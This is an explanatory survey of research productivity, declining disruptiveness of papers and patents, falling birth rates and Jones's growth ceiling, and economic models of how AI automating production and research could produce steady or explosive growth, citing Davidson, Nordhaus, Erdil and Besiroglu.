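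Ando, Bessen and Wang, in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find that returns to research rose sharply in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. But competition between technologies also rose sharply, and new products made old ones obsolete sooner. Each firm gains from its research partly by reducing the value of its rivals' research, so high returns to individual firms can coexist with slow growth overall.

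### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations can be used to study research without measuring productivity. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analysed 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. The researchers checked whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's sources. After the structure of DNA was published in 1953, for example, biologists could cite it and ignore the earlier models it had replaced. But a paper that refines an existing method gets cited together with that method.

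The CD index turns this into a number:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite the paper alone, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that purely consolidates, to 1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant. Park and his co-authors counted citations in the first five years after publication.

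The average disruption index for papers fell by 92% to 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. In the physical sciences it dropped from 0.36 to about zero. For patents it fell by 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) points out, while the total number of works grew enormously. This resembles Jones's picture of a growing number of researchers producing steady output.

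Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing references in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score from the published histograms, though they were still in the averages. Suppose 30% of early records score 1 for this reason and the rest average 0.05. The overall average is 0.34. If later databases are more complete and only 5% of records lack references, the average falls to 0.10 even though science hasn't changed.

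When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references, and the average index still fell.

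Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' main database is much worse than their own. It has about three times as many works without references, and a fifth of the records they could match are not research. These include editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 also appear in the database used in the original study, and 45 of those have their references there. They also argue that the shuffling test is weak evidence, because shuffling leaves one term of the index, R, largely intact. With that term removed, disruptiveness still declines in the real data and stays flat in the shuffled data.

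Park and colleagues' most important answer is a regression that uses the critics' own correction for missing references. The index still falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They note that the drop for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). The drop is also less than a quarter of the original one in the physical sciences, though the regression adjusts for changes in citation habits as well as for missing references.

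The critics are right that missing references inflated the reported decline, but the reply gives good reasons to think a smaller decline is real. The children's books don't justify the original figure, because removing the works that score 1 also nearly eliminated the decline in the original study's own database. However, that test discards genuinely disruptive papers along with the faulty records. Neither side's result is strong evidence about the speed of progress, since a paper that turns a rough theory into a working vaccine may score low and still save millions of lives.

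### Which causes would slow AI researchers too

If people have already made the easy discoveries in a field, an AI faces the same remaining problems. The cancer data are consistent with this kind of depletion, although research productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, from more than eight years of life saved per trial for every 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. A field can evidently get easier before it gets harder. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young fields, including AI. New fields could in principle offset depletion indefinitely, but the aggregate figures suggest that they haven't arrived fast enough to do so since the 1930s.

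In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different cause, the burden of knowledge. As a field matures, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, presumably because each person masters a smaller part of the field. This probably explains only some of the decline. Five extra years of training shorten a 40-year career by an eighth, and even with the added work of coordinating a team of specialists, the loss is much smaller than a 41-fold fall. AI systems would largely escape this burden, because a company can train a model once and then run many copies with the same broad knowledge, while every human researcher has to learn from scratch.

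AI would also avoid the fall in average productivity that occurs when a larger share of the workforce goes into research and the extra recruits tend to be less suited to it, a problem described by Ekerdt and Wu and summarised by Fort and colleagues. The thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, but copies may be more likely to duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, and only weak diminishing returns to the growing stock of ideas. If duplication was the larger problem for people with different educations and interests, it could be worse for identical copies.

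Poor incentives may also explain why research takes more effort. Universities reward scientists for publishing often, which encourages them to split their results into small papers and avoid risky projects. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that a fall in publicly funded basic research may have made other research less productive. AI researchers wouldn't need to publish to advance their careers, but they would work on whatever their owners chose, and companies that now pay people to defend a market share could pay for AI to do the same.

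How far the historical r applies to AI depends on which of these causes explains the decline. If depletion explains most of it, the estimates apply to AI roughly unchanged. If training and weaker recruits explain much of it, AI researchers should do better than the human record suggests. Even if depletion explains all of it, progress in some fields could still accelerate. For four decades, each advance in chip density took more research effort than the last, yet every doubling of effort still produced five doublings of density. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of engineers, progress would have sped up.

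## 2020 to 2022: falling birth rates and the forecast that growth will end

In semi-endogenous growth theory, steady progress depends on a growing population. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?*, circulated in 2020 and published in 2022, examines what happens if the population shrinks. Women in rich countries were already having fewer than two children on average, and Jones saw no reason why families should have exactly the number that keeps a population stable. Earlier models had assumed a growing or constant population, and people usually expected the world's population to settle at 8 to 10 billion.

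### How far birth rates have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates for each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps the population of a rich country constant in the long run. Jones's figures for 2015 to 2020 were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. By 2020 the rate may have dropped to 1.3 in China and 2.0 in India, according to the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill.

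IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the world average was 2.3 births per woman in the United Nations' 2024 figures, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1. The UN (2024) expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it had expected ten years earlier.

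In a more pessimistic paper of August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that the world needs a fertility rate of about 2.2 to replace its population, because more children die young in poor countries, and that humanity has probably just fallen below it. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the UN's central projection puts the fall below replacement two decades away, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Their long-run fertility trend is downward in 219 countries and territories and has clearly levelled off in none, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The UN's recent downward revision supports the earlier peak. But nobody has a well-tested theory of where fertility will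 settle, so any forecast for 2100 is largely an extrapolation.

Falling birth rates take a long time to affect research. A population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, and a child born in 2026 will probably not work in a laboratory before about 2050.

### Why a shrinking research force leaves a ceiling

Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η, so that L₀ · e^(−ηt) of them remain after t years. The idea production function depends on L^λ, which then falls at the rate λη. Added up over the whole future, it comes to

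total of L^λ = L₀^λ / (λη)

The total is finite even though research never stops, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. The level of technology depends on this total:

A_max^β = A₀^β + β · a · L₀^λ / (λη)

The starting growth rate is g₀ = a · L₀^λ · A₀^(−β), so a · L₀^λ can be replaced by g₀ · A₀^β. Taking the root then gives the ceiling:

A_max = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

In Jones's example, technology starts out growing at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year. With λ = 1, all future research amounts to 100 years of work at today's level. Jones takes β = 3 as a rough estimate for the whole economy, so A³ rises from 1 to 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100, or 4. Technology and income per person therefore level off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times today's level. Allowing for duplication, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2, raises the limit to 1.9 times. If ideas didn't get harder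 to find, the limit would be 2.7 times.

Jones adds that when ideas get harder to find, technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Those figures match a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. With the 1% decline in his example, the same formula gives 49 to 73 years.

The table compares this case, with β = 3, to research forces that stay constant or grow. Today's technology is 1.

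| Research force | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.83 | 3.88 | No limit |
| Constant | 1.36 | 1.59 | 2.15 | No limit |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The rows differ little over the first fifty years. Growth slows sharply in all of them, mostly because ideas get harder to find, and the shrinking population makes the slowdown only somewhat worse. After three centuries, population matters most.

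Better education can't easily make up for a shrinking population. Sixteen years of schooling make a researcher more productive, but each generation starts from nothing, so the same schooling brings each one to roughly the same level. Having fewer people share the existing machines doesn't help much either, because machines wear out at 3% to 5% a year, faster than the population is likely to shrink. If people also forgot old knowledge at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall.

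### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In it, income per person levels off while the population shrinks towards zero. In the opposite outcome, the "Expanding Cosmos", population and income both grow for ever. The outcome depends on whether women have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer than about two children, which is a small difference for any one family.

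He then lets people in the model choose how many children to have. Parents value their own children but ignore the ideas those children may discover, which benefit everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. Jones sets the numbers so that people spend an eighth of their time raising children and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. If they instead made the best choice for society, counting the value of new ideas, they would spend 46% of their time raising children, and the population would grow by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%. Even in the Expanding Cosmos, then, income would grow slowly by present standards, and people would have to live very differently.

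Delay matters because the stock of knowledge keeps rising as the population falls, so an extra person adds less and less in proportion to what people already know. This weakens the case for having more children, which leads to fewer people and weakens the case further. In Jones's calibration, the turning point comes when TFP growth drops below about 0.1% a year. A society that adopts the best policy before then moves to the Expanding Cosmos, but after that point even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

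The remaining people in the model could still have large families. They are trapped only in the sense that, given their preferences, the benefits no longer justify what they would give up. People who cared more about having descendants might choose differently. If TFP starts out growing at 1% a year, Jones's equation takes about 240 years to reach the turning point, so governments could wait a few decades without losing their chance to act.

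Jones says that his results are not a forecast. Groups with high fertility could come to make up most of the population, for example. He mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Medicine could also reduce deaths enough for the population to grow despite few births, or AI could take over enough research to keep living standards rising.

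### Where American growth came from

Growth could slow well before the population shrinks. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones divides the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into five sources:

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it can't continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
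| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | Waste can't fall below zero |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Continues only if population keeps growing |

For most of the twentieth century, average schooling rose by almost a year per decade, and each year of school raises a worker's output by 5% to 7%. That accounts for the first row. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs.

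The other rows are less certain. The figure for better use of workers and capital comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources. The last two rows depend on the assumption that r, the returns to research, is one-third. If r were one-half, population growth would account for 0.5 points instead of 0.3.

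If population growth were the only remaining source of economic growth, incomes would grow by about 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double. Even that assumes the labour force grows by 1% a year, which the birth figures make unlikely. If the population stopped growing, the remaining 0.3% income growth would disappear too.

Jones's accounting doesn't show when the temporary sources of growth will run out. Schooling has nearly levelled off, but the share of people doing research could still rise a lot. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or between one and two for every thousand people. If that share rose by 2% a year, the rate Jones infers for recent decades, it would take about a century to reach one person in a hundred. This rise, the largest temporary source, could therefore continue past 2100 if someone pays for the researchers and the new recruits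 are good enough.

However, the number of researchers is already growing more slowly. In the United States, growth fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, it fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%, but some Chinese research in those years went into catching up with existing technology.

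### Researchers the world has missed

Apart from automation, Jones sees unused talent as the main force that could offset the slowdown. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more. As poorer countries develop, the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold. If r is one-third, this would eventually make technology 1.4 to 1.9 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

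Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could raise growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year for the next century. Children from poor neighbourhoods are also less likely to become inventors than richer children with the same maths scores, partly because they meet fewer inventors while growing up.

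Together, the estimates for developing countries and for women come to 0.5 to 0.7 points a year, which would offset less than half of the 1.7 points that Jones calls temporary. These gains would be temporary too, because a country can stop excluding people only once. Some countries' populations may also shrink before their talented people are found. What We Owe The Future relies on a forecast in which China's population falls to 732 million by 2100 while Nigeria's rises to 791 million. Finding the missing researchers would then depend increasingly on African schools and universities.

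### Karnofsky's argument from the size of the galaxy

Karnofsky's 2021 essay for Cold Takes, *This Can't Go On*, argues that growth cannot continue forever because the galaxy has too few atoms, an argument that does not depend on a theory of research. If the economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and become roughly 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

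Karnofsky thinks growth must therefore give way to stagnation, to an explosion that runs into physical limits, or to collapse. An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

Some readers objected that creative people can keep making life better without using more matter. Karnofsky defends his argument in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The objection makes the date when growth would end less certain, because GDP measures what people value, not how many atoms they use. But people would have to keep finding ways to make life 2% better with the same atoms every year for thousands of years. There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed number of atoms, so the improvements must end eventually, whether or not they last 8,200 years.

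### Does the limit tell us anything about this century?

The arithmetic alone is almost no guide to when growth will change, because it allows for 82 more centuries at today's rate. If the change were equally likely to come in any of those centuries, the chance of it coming in the next hundred years would be about 1.2%.

Karnofsky's argument also relies on fast growth being recent. What We Owe The Future, which borrows his argument, dates the start of the present era to about 250 years ago. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that assumes we are observing such an era at a random point in its life. Under this rule, the chance that the era ends within the next 100 years is 100/(250 + 100), or 29%. This number is much larger, but it comes entirely from the random-point assumption and does not depend on the size of the galaxy. It also does not help to decide between stagnation,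 explosion and collapse.

The argument is still a good answer to anyone who dismisses both forecasts by assuming that growth will stay at about 2% forever. But any claim about growth this century requires evidence about a particular cause, such as falling birth rates or AI that can do research.

### MacAskill's odds of stagnation

In the chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly steady. By his deliberately cautious estimate, each doubling of technology now needs about four times as much research effort as the last. He doubts that human researchers can keep meeting this need as fewer people are born.

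In the What We Owe The Future notes he gives his odds for the period up to 2100:

| Path of the world economy | MacAskill's probability |
|---|---|
| Slower growth, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Faster growth, perhaps driven by AI | 30% |
| Continued growth of 2% to 4% a year | 25% |
| A global catastrophe that kills billions | 10% |

He stresses that these numbers are very uncertain, and they depend heavily on his view of AI. He believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would be enough to speed growth up about tenfold, and that stagnation would therefore mean AGI had not arrived. He gives fast growth a 30% chance, which leaves 70% for the other three outcomes, and he gives half of that to stagnation. Someone who accepts his reasoning about human research but gives AI-driven growth an 80% chance, and splits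 the rest the same way, would give stagnation only 10%.

The AGI forecasts MacAskill cites varied greatly. Davidson's central estimate was a 20% chance by 2100, while the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought 60% to 90% might be reasonable for a similar kind of AI. MacAskill's 30% was near the bottom of these forecasts. His book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and by 2025 he was writing with Moorhouse about how to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

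Stagnation worries him partly because it could last. Only one country has to restart growth, which favours a short pause. But if the world's cultures become more alike, they might all stop valuing science, and a smaller population would make a restart harder. He illustrates the expected length with a 90% chance that stagnation lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years:

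0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The average is 1,180 years, but 1,000 of those years come from the unlikely long case. If that case had a 1% chance instead, the average would be about 300 years. The evidence for such a long stagnation is weak, because every society would have to fail to restart growth for far longer than any modern institution has lasted. Groups that keep having many children would also have plenty of time to reverse the fall in population.

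### Why the date of AI matters more when the population is shrinking

People still have to do the research that produces AI able to replace them, and a shrinking research force has only a limited amount of work left in it. Suppose that this AI requires a fixed amount of further research, measured in years of work at today's level. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, it arrives after the following number of years:

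| Research still needed | Research force grows 1% a year | Constant | Shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of today's work | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 years | 41 | 50 | 69 |
| 90 years | 64 | 90 | 230 |
| 110 years | 74 | 110 | Never |

Falling birth rates hardly matter for AI if it is twenty years away, but if it needs a century or more of research at today's level, a shrinking research force may never develop it. The table is too pessimistic about AI in particular, because the field is small and can recruit from other fields, so its workforce can keep growing long after the total number of researchers starts to fall.

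A delay in the arrival of such AI would also do more harm if the population were shrinking. A growing population would still make slow progress indefinitely without it, while a shrinking one would approach a limit, and AI would be one of the few ways past it.

AI that only helps human researchers might not keep growth from ending. In Jones's example with β = 3, tools that permanently made every researcher ten times as productive would raise the ceiling on technology from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's level. Removing the ceiling would require tools that keep improving fast enough to offset the fall in the number of researchers, or AI that does research without humans.

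## 2017 to 2023: economists model the automation of research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models how growth changes as machines take over production and research one task at a time. The result depends on whether machines take over every task or only most of them, and on how well one task can substitute for another. The first Jones is Benjamin, who proposed the burden of knowledge. The second is Charles, who first circulated his Empty Planet forecast in 2020, three years after helping to model a way to avoid that outcome. The paper came out in final form in 2019, and most later arguments about AI and growth start from it.

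### Two tasks, one of them automated

Suppose a laboratory has two researchers. One designs experiments and the other runs them. Let x be the number of designs and y the number of experiments run, both starting at 1 a week. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and the lab needs both. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lab's output is

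output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

Now AI takes over the design work and produces ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many designs. If the researcher who used to do it helps run experiments instead of leaving, y doubles.

| Designs a week | Elasticity 0.5, one person runs experiments | Elasticity 0.5, both people run experiments | Elasticity 1, one person | Elasticity 2, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
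| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | No limit | No limit |

With complements, nearly all of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in designs. After that, better AI designers add almost nothing because the lab is waiting for experiments. Moving the second researcher raises the limit from 2 to 4 but doesn't remove it.

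Automating design also reduces its share of the value of the lab's output, from half at the start to about 1% when the lab has a hundred designs a week and one person running experiments. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of services that improve slowly grows. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow industries or, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

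The economists have good reasons to assume an elasticity below 1. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira set it at 1, which implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads. Neither rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century. An elasticity above 1 fits the evidence even worse, because researchers would not be essential and accumulating ordinary machines would cause explosive growth without any AI.

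The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If people still do a fraction f of them, σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

This assumes that everyone moves to the remaining tasks. In the laboratory f and σ are both one-half, which gives 4.

### Steady automation gives steady growth

A factor of 4 is a one-time gain, so the economy has to keep automating to keep growing. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that begins with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2% a year. After a few centuries machines do almost everything, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are scarce and expensive.

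Research works in much the same way. A single round of automation acts like hiring more researchers: technology ends up more advanced, but growth returns to its old rate. If machines take over a fraction θ (theta) of the remaining research tasks every year, the people who are left concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and the long-run growth rate becomes

g = (n + θ/(1−σ)) / β

when λ is 1. Without automation this is the λn/β of semi-endogenous growth theory. With σ = 0.5 and θ = 1%, automation contributes as much as a research force growing by 2% a year. If β is 0.8 and the number of researchers is constant, technology grows at 2.5% a year indefinitely.

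The formula appears to offer a way around Jones's ceiling, because a research force shrinking by 1% a year would still have an effective size that grows by 1%. But it holds only if machines stay plentiful compared with effective researchers. Aghion and colleagues note that they do when β is below 1. With the β of about 3 that Bloom's team found for the whole economy, or with fewer and fewer workers to build the machines, machines could run short, and growth would be slower than the formula predicts.

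### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity by a particular date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

| What machines do | Result |
|---|---|
| Some research tasks, with no further automation | A one-time gain, then the old growth rate |
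| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year | Steady growth at a higher rate |
| All of production, while technology keeps improving | Type I: ever faster growth |
| All of research | Type II if β is below 1 |
| Enough of both production and research, with an elasticity of exactly 1 | Type II |

When machines do all of production, output is A · K, where K is capital, and it grows at

g + sA − δ

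Here g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, people invest 20% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year and technology grows by 1% a year. The economy then grows by 6% a year. Once A has doubled, it grows by 16% a year, and once A has doubled again, by 36%. But at 1% a year each doubling takes 70 years, so even an explosion of this type can take more than a century to raise growth to 30% a year.

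Fully automating research has a stronger effect, because better technology then speeds up further technological progress. The condition for an explosion is the familiar r above 1, which is the same as β below 1 when λ = 1.

The last row of the table shows that a singularity does not require complete automation if tasks are slightly easier to substitute for one another. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research and β is 0.5, the equations reach infinity in finite time. If β is 3, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks. Raising the elasticity from just below 1 to 1 can therefore change the result from a bounded gain to a singularity.

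The same paper raises several objections to the explosions it models. Ideas may be too hard to find, and AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond". AI might also fail to improve some essential input. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. If each invention needs a final step by a human, and AI makes every new product obsolete almost at once, nobody can profit from that step, so innovation may peter out.

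### Nordhaus looks for early signs

Economic statistics might show signs of an intelligence explosion before it happens. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for them. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, and modelled an economy in which "information capital", meaning computers and software, can replace other inputs with an elasticity above 1. When he simulated it with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that gets 10% more effective every year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Workers were left with a tiny share of income, but total income grew so much that their wages still rose, by 200% a year in year 80.

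These are the tests in Nordhaus's 2017 draft, with American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour with an elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below the 1950s | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
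| Capital grows faster than output | Slowly falling relative to output since 1960 | Failed | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Passed | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside computing speeds up, which would reveal gains the statistics miss | No broad rise | Failed | – |

The published version has seven tests. According to Davidson, five failed and the other two pointed to a singularity in about 2100. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes two signs that the draft does not list: cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

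Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products that improve fastest. Across 89 categories since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This is Baumol's cost disease again, though it slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The tests described the economy around 2014 reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about later years. AI was a tiny part of investment at the time, and a technology has to be large before it changes a whole country's capital share. The dates are also straight-line projections of trends that Nordhaus didn't fully understand. He thought the rise in capital's share might partly reflect housing or measurement errors.

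### Davidson's loop from output to AI workers

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a roughly 80% chance by 2100 of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson examined whether economics ruled that out. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

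His argument has Kremer's model at its centre. The demographic transition broke that model's loop between output and population, but if AI can do any job a person can, a firm can turn output into workers once more by building them:

more ideas → more output → more AI workers → more ideas

Davidson thinks that if this loop made growth accelerate before, we should expect it to do so again.

Ideas getting harder to find is a weaker objection here than it is to an explosion in AI software. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the condition. Suppose doubling all the machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^d. Growth then accelerates if

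r + d > 1

If someone could copy every factory and every AI worker in it, output should double, so d would be 1 and any positive r would be enough. With an r of 0.32, from Bloom's figures for the American economy, d has to be above 0.68, meaning that doubling the inputs must raise output by at least 60%. For AI software on a fixed stock of chips, d is zero because the hardware isn't being copied, so r alone has to exceed 1. Several later models deal only with this narrower loop.

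Davidson gave weight to the evidence against explosive growth. In a 2018 survey of economists and other experts, no respondent saw even a 10% chance that income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey didn't mention AI or growth before 1900, and the experts rated their own expertise on the subject at 6 out of 10. Nordhaus's tests lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

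Davidson also built a rough statistical model that avoids one fault of Roodman's, which predicted growth of about 7% for 2019. Davidson's model starts from today's growth rate and, each time output doubles, multiplies that rate by a factor drawn at random from history. This moved the median date of explosive growth from the 2040s to 2093, with a 15% chance that it never happens. He didn't take the exact numbers seriously, and the model still relies on the doubtful ancient data.

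In the report's conclusion, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one-third that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, he put the overall chance at about 30%. He thought growth would most likely slow down if such AI didn't arrive.

### AI workers at $15,000 each

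Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. According to one argument for explosive growth, if AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow by 30% a year without any new ideas, just by building more AI workers and the machines they use.

They took a common estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that much computing cost about $15,000 for an AI worker. Their model gives growth above 30% if the cost is below

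$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that people invest. With s at 20%, which is normal for a Western country, the limit is almost exactly $15,000.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is possible according to the same source, the economy would have to invest its entire output. The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes that software can match the efficiency of a brain. But chip prices had been halving about every two and a half years, so waiting ten years would cut the cost by a factor of 16. Erdil and Besiroglu didn't strongly endorse the conclusion, but they thought it showed that growth could explode even if research turned out to be much harder than expected. They therefore judged it "very unlikely" that the difficulty of research alone would prevent an explosion.

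### Will machines take over everything?

Besiroglu defended a similar position against Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk magazine in June 2023. They counted growth as explosive if it was at least ten times the average of the past century for at least ten years. A decade at 20% a year would bring as much growth as about 90 years at 2%. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80% likely this century. Multiplying his two estimates gives a 52% chance of explosive growth, in line with the even odds in his paper.

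Clancy's best argument was that American growth had stayed at 2% even as machines replaced dockers, assembly workers and the people who once did calculations by hand. The workers moved to other tasks, which companies also had an incentive to automate. He explained the steady growth with the model of Aghion and his co-authors. If machines take over 1% of research tasks every year, 1% of researchers are free to help with the rest. If every task also gets 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady.

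Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each did one narrow job, and that engineers had to design them and factories had to reorganise around them. A single AI model can learn many jobs at once, and companies can improve it largely by buying more computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. He expected that once there was enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks, there would be enough to automate 90% within a few decades. Clancy pointed out that the extra computing power had not yet changed economic growth.

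The disagreement partly comes down to arithmetic. In the steady-growth model, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year and never finish. Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines that take over a constant share of the *original* tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 1% of the original tasks a year, the formula for the limit gives these growth rates:

| Tasks still done by people | Growth that year if machines take 1% of the remaining tasks | Growth that year if machines take 1% of the original tasks |
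|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 23% |
| 5% | 2% | 56% |
| 2% | 2% | 300% |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first few decades. A century of steady growth alongside steady automation is what Clancy's forecast implies, but the early part of the other path would look the same. This history is evidence against sudden effects from *partial* automation, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of automating the last few tasks.

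### How large a bottleneck can be

Besiroglu argued that explosive growth doesn't require full automation. The formula for the limit shows why, and how much his argument depends on the elasticity. The table gives the largest possible rise in output.

| Tasks people still do | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |
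| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

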